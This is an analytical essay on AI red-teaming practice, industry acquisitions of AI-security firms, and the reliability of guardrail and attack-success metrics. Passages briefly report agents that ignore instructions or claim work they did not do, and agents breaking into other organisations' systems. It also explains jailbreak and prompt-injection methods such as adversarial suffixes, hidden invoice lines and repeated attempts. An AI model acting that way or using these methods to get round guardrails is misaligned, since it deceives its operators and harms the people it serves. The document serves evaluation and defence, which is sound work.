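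Another benefit of the security approach is that testers must say which attackers they are imitating. Sinha and colleagues report criticism that jailbreak research pursues small gains in attack success rate when an attacker could get the same content from a web search. They recommend that a red team describe likely attackers, including their aims and resources, and then look for the easiest route those attackers could take. They also praise network security's large, well-maintained collections of free tools, which let a team clear away simple faults before looking for complicated ones. Their claim that AI red-teaming tools are mostly neglected research code seems too strong, since PyRIT came out of Microsoft's daily work, but they are right that many of these tools concentrate on the model and ignore the software around it.

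Nobody has yet tested the proposal. Sinha and colleagues wrote a position paper that relies on earlier reviews, and they do not compare a merged team with two separate ones. The interviews in China suggest where the proposal might fail. With a written agreement that covered the systems behind the forecasts, the weather testers could have objected when managers told them to stop. But the organisation under test sets the scope, and the red team agrees to put that organisation's goals first. An organisation that wants its defenders to win can write a narrow scope, and honest testers will respect it. Rules of engagement therefore help most when the organisation wants to know its weaknesses.

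### People outside the agreement

The people an AI system affects usually have no part in such an agreement. Suppose the insurer's chatbot treats invoices with spelling mistakes as suspicious, so customers who write in a second language wait longer for their money. No attacker is involved, and the insurer may lose nothing for years. A security team could follow its rules perfectly and still miss the problem because nobody had put it in scope.

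Sinha and colleagues would bring in specialists when a test's goals include social harms, but the insurer would still have to think of the problem first. The testers Ren and colleagues interviewed seldom used research about users, and gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. One said teenagers, and another said only the customers of her company's shopping platform.

Specialists cannot always anticipate how users will react either. Psychologists helped design and test the therapy system, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires in a chat, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires. To address this kind of gap, *Reality Check* (2025) recommends testers from varied backgrounds and exercises that combine experts with members of the public, so that testers can learn from one another's discoveries. It also recommends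 trials in ordinary use to find out whether the weaknesses that attackers discover matter to anyone else and whether other problems appear.

Feffer and colleagues add that "diversity" among testers means little until someone specifies which risk it is meant to address. Speakers of less common languages are the right people to check whether safeguards fail in those languages, but they have no special insight into leaked credit card numbers. When people disagree about what counts as harmful, the choice of testers also partly determines the result. One collection of tests that the team reviewed measures whether models follow Chinese values, while others probably reflect the values of English-speaking countries.

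A security test works best when everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as failure, such as a copied database. For biased or insulting replies, deciding what counts as failure can be most of the work, and a tight scope may settle the question before the people affected have had a say. Complete freedom also causes problems, as Anthropic found when crowd workers reused whichever attacks earned them money fastest. Strict rules and open exploration are easier to combine than the argument over which profession should own red-teaming suggests. A team could have strict rules about legal protection, private warnings and records, and still reserve a week for testers to follow anything that seems odd.

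### Questions to ask and results to compare

Feffer and colleagues offer a "question bank" for any team to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the team should state which version of the model it will test, what safeguards are already in place, which weakness it is looking for and why, how much risk is acceptable, and what would count as success. It should also describe its members, their possible blind spots and their incentives. During the exercise, it should record its time, computing power, access and tools, and whether a real attacker would have as much. Afterwards, it should state who may read the report, who must fix the faults, how the fixes will be checked, and who is accountable.

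A published account of red-teaming should at least give the resources used, how the results compared with the original goals, the steps taken in response, and the other tests done on the same system. This information would have settled many of the questions that Feffer and colleagues could not answer about their six cases. Companies could provide most of it without revealing dangerous prompts, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit it.

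The list would not relieve the pressure that the testers in China described. A tester whose boss wants the defenders to win could report this under "incentives", but the boss might well see the report first. Feffer and colleagues present the list as a starting point and had not tested it with working teams.

Georgetown University's CSET (2025) based its recommendations on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. The participants agreed that red-teaming had no established best practices. CSET warns that a test can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, although people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

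To make results more informative, CSET suggests testing a model both with and without its guardrails. Suppose the hidden line in the invoice works in 3 of 20 tries with the insurer's guardrail on. If it works in 12 of 20 with the guardrail off, the guardrail is probably stopping most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If it works in only 4 of 20, the model was already resisting most of them, and the insurer may be paying for very little. The score with the guardrail on is the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires only a second run.

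CSET also proposes measuring edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. Testers could compare the prompts that get past the guardrails of successive versions of a model to see how much an old attack has to change before it works again. Edit distance would be easy to calculate, but somebody would still have to read the prompts, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while fifty added words may be padding.

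CSET agrees with Majumdar and with Sinha that testers should examine whole systems where they can, including the other services that an application exchanges data with. It recommends releasing a product to a small group of users first, so that testers can learn how people actually use it. It also raises the possibility of listing what a model may do, which could be a much shorter list than everything it must not do, and having testers check those limits. That would suit a claims chatbot with three or four tasks much better than a general assistant.

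CSET proposed that NIST, or another respected standards body, collect and publish good practice, since companies understandably keep some details of their tests private. Its participants found it harder to say what would make companies test better. One possibility is to make developers liable for harm their models cause, but harm from a model's output is hard to quantify, and a liable company may still keep its methods secret. Because broad AI laws met strong resistance in 2024, CSET thought narrower rules had a better chance, such as rules to protect children or prevent nonconsensual sexual images.

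## 2024–2026: security companies buy the AI-testing start-ups

While researchers debated what red-teaming should include, large security companies bought the start-ups that sold it. Eight vendors had made such purchases within 18 months, according to *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which the market-research firm Forrester published in autumn 2025. OpenAI also bought one in 2026, although it makes some of the models that the start-ups' customers want to test.

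### Where the start-ups came from

Some of the firms grew out of academic research. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, co-founded Robust Intelligence in 2019, when attacks on machine learning were still studied mostly in universities. In 2023, researchers at the company and at Yale published a way to automate jailbreaks, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an attack and another discards the versions least likely to work. The company sold automated tests of customers' models and a filter to put in front of those models.

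Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, came from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he and his colleagues showed how to compute a string of seemingly meaningless characters that makes a chatbot answer a harmful request when an attacker adds it to the end of the request. Strings computed on freely available models often worked on commercial ones too, much as Szegedy's adversarial digits had fooled a second classifier ten years earlier. Gray Swan now helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

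Lakera, a Zurich firm, became known for Gandalf, a game released in 2023 in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Each level adds a stronger defence. The players gave Lakera a huge collection of attacks at almost no cost, and the company used it for the guardrail it sold to businesses.

Promptfoo's founders were software engineers. Ian Webster had worked at the chat service Discord and Michael D'Angelo at Smile Identity, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* reports that they began in 2024 with a free tool for checking prompts and replies, which grew into a commercial platform. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo say they made this change because they saw that adversarial testing was the biggest obstacle to customers releasing AI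 products, especially in large companies. So Promptfoo's move into red-teaming responded to its customers' approval procedures more than to any discovery about attacks.

### The deals

Several buyers did not disclose what they paid, so many of the prices below are estimates or press reports. Forrester compiled the figures for 2024 and 2025. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the prices of CrowdStrike's two purchases. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. The nearest guide is the start-up's valuation in its July 2025 funding round, which Kovacs takes from the data company PitchBook.

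| Announced | Buyer | Target | Reported price | Source of the price | What the buyer uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimate) | Forrester | Testing AI models within Cisco's cloud security service |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Forrester | Prisma, its platform for securing AI |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Forrester | Monitoring how a company's staff use generative AI |
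| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Forrester | Defences around running models, in its application-security suite |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Forrester | Guardrails for language models and agents |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Not disclosed; valued at $86 million in 2025 | Kovacs | Testing inside Frontier, its platform for AI agents |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | $400 million | Otto, citing the Wall Street Journal | Falcon Observe, which traces what agents do and why |
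| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million | Otto, citing the Wall Street Journal | Automated attacks on models and agents before release |

Forrester also lists CrowdStrike buying Pangea for $260 million, Cato Networks buying Aim Security for $300–350 million, and Tenable buying Apex Security for about $105 million. It puts the total for its eight deals at upwards of $2 billion, but the prices it lists add up to more than $2.5 billion, which suggests how rough the figures are.

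CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay four times as much for Fiddler, which mainly monitors agents, as for Dreadnode, which tests them by attacking them. Fiddler's age probably explains part of the difference. It was founded in 2018 and had raised $100 million, while Dreadnode was founded in 2023 and raised $14 million in its early-2025 round, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Monitoring also brings in money every day an agent runs, while a customer can stop paying for tests once a product is on the market.

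In August 2026 Anaconda, which distributes programming tools to data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports. In November Vanta agreed to buy Pillar Security, whose software finds, tests and protects AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's November *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Vanta mainly helps companies collect evidence for security audits, so the same company will test AI agents and help prepare the audit evidence.

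These are small sums for the security industry. In the same month, CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, a cloud-security company, more than 400 times the reported price of Dreadnode. SecurityWeek tracked 426 security deals in 2025, and only 13 of them involved AI companies.

### Bundling

According to Forrester, the buyers wanted skilled staff, a faster route to market and start-ups that already had some large customers. Above all, none wanted to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI security. DiMaggio and Powell would call this imitation. The start-ups also had reasons to sell, since customers' security budgets were tight and a small firm could not easily meet every country's rules about where suppliers must be based.

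An acquired product also reaches customers through contracts they have already signed. Suppose the insurer with the claims chatbot values an independent scanner at $50,000 a year and a less thorough one from its existing security supplier at $35,000. If the supplier includes its scanner at no extra charge, the independent firm can charge at most the $15,000 difference. The insurer must also vet any new supplier. If vetting costs $10,000 in staff time, the insurer would pay at most $5,000 for the better scanner in the first year.

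These numbers are invented, and suppliers may well charge extra for the new features. Forrester advises security chiefs to ask whether the features will be bundled or sold separately. But the numbers illustrate how a better scanner can lose to one that is merely good enough, and why a supplier gains little by improving a part of the bundle that nobody buys on its own. Bundling may also lead an insurer that would never have bought a separate scanner to run one, and even a mediocre scan finds some faults.

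### Selling the test with the remedy

Robust Intelligence and Lakera both knew how attacks worked and sold filters against them, and the large vendors have connected that knowledge to the filters more closely. CrowdStrike (2026) plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into recommended policies for Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents while they run. Promptfoo's commercial platform similarly turns weaknesses found in a scan into rules that block matching inputs, outputs and tool calls, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

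This is convenient for customers because a blocking rule can take effect the same day, while engineers may need weeks to work through a long list of findings.

The arrangement makes the next test harder to interpret. If a scan finds 40 hidden lines that fool the insurer's chatbot and the supplier converts them into 40 rules, the same scan a week later will find 40 fewer successful attacks. The rules protect against those 40 lines, but the scan cannot measure whether they would stop others, such as a new line written with the rules in mind.

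The supplier's incentives also change with the sale. Every successful attack helps the supplier sell the guardrail before the insurer buys it, but counts against the supplier's own product afterwards. The supplier earns nothing, before or after the sale, from recommending that the insurer take verification status only from the insurer's own records, although that would make the hidden line useless.

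CrowdStrike will also let a customer's staff reclassify findings and change their severity, which will automatically update the dashboard totals. Scanners' judges make so many mistakes that some human correction is essential, and CrowdStrike says staff will document their reasons. But this will let the people whose system is being tested change its score, so anyone relying on the score should ask for the original results and the list of corrections.

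### Labels that buyers recognise

CrowdStrike says Dreadnode's reports will match each finding to the OWASP list for language models, a newer OWASP list for AI agents, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's framework. Customers can export the reports and use them to decide whether to release a product. Promptfoo already labelled findings this way. The security vendors that help write and sponsor OWASP's lists now sell products that use those lists in their reports.

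In *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, Ashley (2026) cites research by his employer, the analyst firm Futurum, which found that 78% of chief information officers named governance, compliance and data security as the top barriers to wider use of AI. He calls this a "procurement gate" and argues that OpenAI bought Promptfoo to get customers through it, making the purchase as much a way to raise revenue as a security investment. Futurum works for many technology companies, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI (2026) gave similar reasoning in its announcement, saying that companies needed to test agents and keep clear records for oversight and accountability.

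As Power's account of auditing would predict, the record is a large part of what the customer is paying for.

### What CrowdStrike means by safety

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, described the November purchases as a move beyond security. In a post on X that Otto quotes, he wrote that security had long meant keeping attackers out, but that "safety is the bigger opportunity". By safety he meant letting a business run its AI as fast as it likes while a person stays in charge.

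This is wider than the usual security view because it covers failures without an attacker. Otto describes the gap the purchases should fill: an agent may hold valid credentials and use only approved tools, yet still make bad decisions, ignore its instructions or claim to have done work it never did. Such behaviour fitted poorly into OWASP's first list, but a large security vendor now has a product for it.

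Kurtz's definition is narrower than the one safety researchers use because it concerns only the business that runs the AI. An agent that does exactly what its owner wants can still cheat or mislead other people. If the claims chatbot delays payments to customers who write in a second language, it still fits Kurtz's definition, and nothing would prompt the person in charge to stop it.

In a separate announcement, Kurtz introduced CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, which lets a person halt any agent. The switch sits outside the model, where, Kurtz wrote, "an agent can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out". That is sound engineering, in line with OWASP's advice to put a refund limit in the payment system. But somebody has to notice the problem before pressing the switch, and by then a fraudulent payment may already have gone through.

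Kurtz also argued that the more certain a company is that it can stop its agents, the more of them it can put to work. Managers will probably behave this way. If they do, companies will use some of the added protection to run more agents, and the total risk could stay the same or rise even as each agent becomes safer. The customer is buying the confidence to deploy agents faster, which is a reasonable thing to sell, though many people would not expect it from a safety product.

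### Promptfoo and its owner

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raised a different problem. Developers use the tool to compare models from competing companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). Promptfoo had 23 employees, but Webster and D'Angelo said that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 of them in a typical month, and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies relied on it. These are the company's own figures, and a firm counts even if only one of its teams uses the tool.

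Promptfoo's founders promised to maintain the free tools for "any AI model or application" and to keep supporting many providers. OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source project while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier. Neither promise specifies how much work will go into each version.

Competitors objected quickly. Rashed wrote in *Why I built a neutral LLM eval framework after Promptfoo joined OpenAI* that the companies building AI systems increasingly own the tools for evaluating them, which he called a conflict of interest. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* applies the same argument to the whole market. By its count, platform companies now own four of the six major independent evaluation vendors, including Galileo, which Cisco bought. LayerLens' conditions for independence are neutrality between vendors, records that nobody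 can secretly alter, tests that anyone can rerun exactly, and no financial stake in the result. The conflict these critics describe exists, though both sell or promote alternatives to Promptfoo and stand to gain from publicizing it.

OpenAI could bias Promptfoo's comparisons without falsifying a score. Promptfoo's guide already lists an OpenAI model as the default judge, and most users probably keep the defaults. OpenAI could also add support for a rival's new model a few weeks late, or write more of the kinds of attacks that its own models handle well. Each decision would have an innocent explanation, so outsiders would have trouble detecting bias.

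Promptfoo's MIT licence limits some of this, because it lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. A suspicious user can swap the judge, add attacks and publish the results, and OpenAI cannot take back what it has already released. But the licence does not oblige OpenAI to release future improvements, and it allows the company to use contributors' work in a closed product. The project had more than 248 contributors at the time of the sale, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

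So far the promises have held. A copy of the project's code from August 2026 still carries the MIT licence, and its description still lists side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This evidence covers five months in which breaking a promise would have attracted the most attention. Ashley expects the real test to come when Frontier's sales plans create pressure to restrict support for other companies' models.

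OpenAI has also made itself more dependent on Promptfoo. In June 2026 it announced the end of Evals, its own hosted service for scoring models' replies, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 31 October as the date existing tests would become read-only and 30 November as the shutdown date. The change makes testing more independent of OpenAI in one respect, because Evals kept tests on OpenAI's platform, whereas a Promptfoo test is a file that developers store with their own code and can run against any model. OpenAI now has a commercial reason to keep the free version working, but its customers have one fewer separate tool.

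The move carries risks for the tests. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild each test by hand and warns that scores may not match, so developers should check any rebuilt judge before relying on it. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to spot, in which a test stops running but the release process still approves the product. An auditor who asked only whether the company had an automated test would miss this failure too.

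### Research and code after the sales

Researchers from the start-ups kept publishing after the sales. In January 2025 Cisco researchers, including some who had come from Robust Intelligence, reported that DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese model, had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. In October 2025, a month after Check Point announced it was buying the company, Lakera released an open benchmark for AI agents with the UK's AI Security Institute. The benchmark used attacks from players of a newer version of Gandalf.

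Both are useful, and both test other companies' models. A security vendor has good reason to publish a competitor's or supplier's failures, because they help sell its guardrails, but much less reason to publish attacks that get past those guardrails. Shortly before its own sale, Promptfoo released ModelAudit, a free scanner that looks for malicious code in model files, and ModelAudit's developer said he had filed seven security advisories against existing scanners. If the team keeps publishing such findings about products from companies its new owner works with, that would be good evidence that it is still free to publish embarrassing results.

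CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode more internally. The team will join CrowdStrike's research laboratory, and data from its tests will help improve SafeMind, CrowdStrike's own family of AI models. This may protect CrowdStrike's customers better, but a weakness recorded only in one vendor's training data doesn't help other firms' customers. Microsoft and MITRE built their shared catalogue of attacks in 2020 to avoid that problem.

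Model makers have continued to buy security firms. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to acquire Opaque Systems, which protects sensitive data while AI software processes it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's October *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). The roundup links the purchase to reports that several of Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year. Opaque doesn't sell a tool for comparing models, so the deal raises fewer questions about independence than OpenAI's.

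### The firms that stayed separate

Some testing firms have raised money instead of selling. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that HiddenLayer, based in Austin, announced $100 million in funding in September 2026. The company plans to spend the money on protecting AI systems while they run, especially agents that write code, so it too is investing in defense.

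Alice, an Israeli firm formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet before using that archive to test AI models. It tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release, and helps businesses that use such models look for leaks and policy breaches. It raised $140 million in August 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*. The chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the round valued Alice at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put the valuation at $700–800 million. Schwartz would not say which models the firm had tested, citing confidentiality.

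Alice is only partly independent of the large vendors. Bloomberg and the Israeli press reported that its investors included SentinelOne, which had bought Prompt Security a year earlier. Dina notes that SentinelOne now holds a stake in a firm selling to the same customers. Alice also works for both the companies that make models and the companies that must decide whether to trust them. A bank that hires Alice to test a chatbot built on a Google model might want to see what Alice found in its work for Google, but confidentiality would probably prevent that.

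Gray Swan does more of its work in public. Its Arena, which opened in September 2024, is a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest, open models from Chinese companies often broke their rules within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but good contestants could usually succeed within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

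Models have since become harder to fool, and most of the systems worth attacking are now agents. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest in indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is hidden in material that an agent reads. Contestants work in simulated environments. A person must supervise every agent and stop it if it misbehaves, and Gray Swan bans contestants who break this rule. These attacks take more technical skill than talking a chatbot into a forbidden reply. Fredrikson said fewer people were both able and willing to do it, and that the community of about 15,000 would have shrunk if the company had not worked to keep it. The new Arena therefore includes beginners' exercises and training certificates.

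Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan also works for some of these companies, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. But contestants earn more by breaking the models, whoever funds the prizes, whereas a consultant who wants next year's contract may soften criticism.

The choice of models in the Arena limits what outsiders can learn from it. The public contests use models with their guardrails on, so a failure shows what an ordinary attacker might achieve. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with the guardrails off, where selected testers sign non-disclosure agreements. It invites the best public contestants to join its paid testing work, which makes serious flaws more likely to be found under contract.

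## 2025–2026: how far guardrail and red-team scores can be trusted

Companies that sell guardrails often advertise a figure such as "blocks 99% of attacks". They usually get this figure by running a fixed set of known attack prompts through the guardrail and counting how many it stops. Most of those prompts were written to fool other models, often before the guardrail existed. The score therefore measures how well the guardrail recognises old attacks, while buyers mostly want to know how well it will stop attacks designed to beat it.

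### What goes into the test set

Developers tend to use the same few public test sets. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests its new detectors on five standard ones. One has only 116 test entries, so a single mistake changes the score by almost a percentage point. Anyone can download these sets, so a vendor may have trained its guardrail on them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that caught every attack based on two well-known jailbreaks with fixed wording. It works partly by comparing prompts with stored examples, so its perfect score on those attacks is weak evidence that it would catch a new one.

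A guardrail's score also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven guardrails on instructions that a party to a contract might plant in it to mislead an AI reviewer. PIGuard, an open-source guardrail, flagged 61% of the sentences containing one type of instruction, but 21%, 7%, 2% and 0% of those containing four other types. It would score 61% on a test with only the first type and 18% on a test with equal numbers of all five. Srivastava and colleagues cite similar research on jailbreaks, in which guardrails' results varied drastically with the style of attack and simple methods sometimes matched the best detectors on unfamiliar data.

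### Testers who adapt

In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence, makes an attempt and uses the result to plan the next one, as a determined attacker would. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff writes that in 2025 he and other researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that published defences did far worse under adaptive testing than their developers had reported.

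*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of an automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic hired an outside firm, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that system, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

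Heaton thinks both numbers can be accurate, and the arithmetic supports him. If each run had carried a 1% risk, the chance of 720 clean runs would have been below one in a thousand. The commissioned test is therefore good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but it cannot rule out attacks it didn't include. Rehberger's rate doesn't measure everyday risk, because he reported one attack he had built to succeed.

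Results from adaptive tests are also harder to compare. A company can repeat a fixed test every month, but an adaptive result depends on who did the testing and for how long. A vendor that reports an adaptive result should at least state the number of attempts.

### A hundred attempts at one per cent

A low success rate per attempt may still give a patient attacker a good chance. If each attempt has probability p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

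1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Repeated attempts are probably not independent, however. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work, and some attacks may never work however often someone repeats them. Suppose the insurer tests its claims chatbot with 100 different hidden lines and finds an average success rate of 1%. If every line works 1% of the time, about 63 of them will have worked at least once after 100 attempts each. If one line always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one line will ever work. The insurer could fix that one weakness in an afternoon, but if every line sometimes works, it has to expect almost any patient attacker to get through. It needs the results for each line to tell these cases apart.

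Zuplo's *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7. A single prompt-injection attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the success rate after 100 adaptive attempts was 5 to 6%. If each attempt were independent and succeeded exactly 0.1% of the time, the rate after 100 attempts would be 9.5%. The difference may be because some targets resisted every attempt, or because of rounding, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt figure would underestimate a persistent attacker's chances by a factor of about 50.

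### False alarms in a million prompts

Guardrails also flag harmless text. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its guardrail detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It catches 990 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms, so 9% of its alerts are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because attacks are rare, as with the errors of a scanner's judge. At a minute per alert, checking them all would take 183 hours a day. If the guardrail blocks prompts automatically, almost 10,000 harmless requests fail. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

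Two vendors have published comparisons that include false alarms, and each ranks its own product first. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* compares DKnownAI Guard with three other products, and GuardionAI's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, compares its ModernGuard with products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The last two columns apply the published rates to the million prompts above.

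| Guardrail | Who measured it | Attacks detected | Harmless entries flagged | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | Its maker | 96.5% | 9.6% | 965 | 95,904 |
| ModernGuard | Its maker, GuardionAI | 84.6% | 16.3% | 846 | 162,837 |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shield | GuardionAI | 27.9% | 2.4% | 279 | 23,976 |
| Google's Model Armor | GuardionAI | 10.7% | 4.7% | 107 | 46,953 |
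| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | GuardionAI | 5.7% | 0.3% | 57 | 2,997 |

Guardrails would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than those in the table. *A Comparative Evaluation* explains that DKnownAI took the 1,018 entries in its comparison from eight public datasets that had originally labelled all their entries malicious or harmful. The entries that its annotators judged harmless therefore probably resembled attacks. The table still shows that a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a guardrail can detect more attacks just by flagging more of everything.

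False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the kind of text. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* measured rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 1.6% for its own system. On web pages, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate among frontier models, about 4 to 5%. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud providers' guardrails commonly misjudged harmless requests to review code. On harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the Granite guardrail's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, while several other guardrails had few or no false alarms.

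Long documents make the problem worse. A guardrail typically reads a contract in pieces, and in Heimann and colleagues' tests one suspicious piece was enough to flag the whole contract. With a 1% false-alarm rate per piece, a harmless contract of 50 pieces would have about a 40% chance of triggering an alarm, by the same formula used for the attacker's 63%. At the vendors' default settings, four of the eleven guardrails flagged more than 60% of the company's 683 ordinary contracts, and the worst flagged 92%. Others flagged almost no ordinary contracts but missed most of the attacks. Heimann and colleagues also wrote a filter of five simple text patterns, and no guardrail matched it on both detection and false alarms.

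### When two success rates can be compared

Red-team scores have the same weakness when people use them to rank models or attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all from Microsoft, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both are valid estimates of the same kind of thing. They liken many published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

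The most obvious difference is the number of attempts. In one study, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established one. But the new method's developers collected 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while they collected only one reply per request for the established method. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded.

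Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent the unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies vary more. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The strongest of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, much of that method's success may have come from repeated attempts.

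The goals may also differ. The 160 "harmful" requests in that study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. The study also reported success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models. Of the ten political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would therefore have a 100% success rate for attacks in that category, with only one clear violation.

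A judge's error rates may differ between two models even when both get the same requests and the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. The second model looks worse only because the judge is more likely to flag its replies, whether or not the attack worked.

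Microsoft sells AI models and safety tools, so it has some interest in how people measure them, and the experiments used old models. But most of the argument is arithmetic that anyone can check. The argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. For example, a hidden line that fools the claims chatbot is worth knowing about whatever its success rate.

An insurer choosing between two suppliers could follow most of Chouldechova and colleagues' advice without a statistician. It would have to write down what counts as success, use the same goals and number of attempts for both products, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each product.

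### Tests by people who don't sell guardrails

Some outside tests favour the products. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, which built a free tool for trying out open-source guardrails, reports that some showed promise at detecting prompt injection but handled faults in an agent's use of tools poorly. PIGuard was effective on emails and tables, according to *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, a notice from WashU, where PIGuard's developers work. But in Heimann and colleagues' test, PIGuard flagged 9% of one company's harmless contracts and 12% of a public collection. Both results can be right, so buyers have good reason to test a guardrail on their own documents.

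General-purpose models did much better than the specialised guardrails on contracts. When Heimann and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 what to look for, it flagged no harmless contracts, and it distinguished every altered contract from its original when the attack tried to direct the review. They also tried having a cheaper model read every contract and Opus check only those the cheaper model flagged. This cost less than a sixth as much, caught 90% of such attacks in one test and raised no false alarms. Heimann and colleagues work for Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software but none of the eleven guardrails, so they had little reason to favour any of them. But they too wrote their attacks in advance, so the models' high scores come from a fixed test.

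*BrowseSafe++* gives another reason to use a separate check. The paper tested fifteen models on tasks involving web pages that contained injected instructions, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed the injected instructions, it recognised the attack when that was its only task. A company could therefore catch many attacks by separately asking its existing model whether a page contains one, although about a quarter of the successful attacks would still get past this check.

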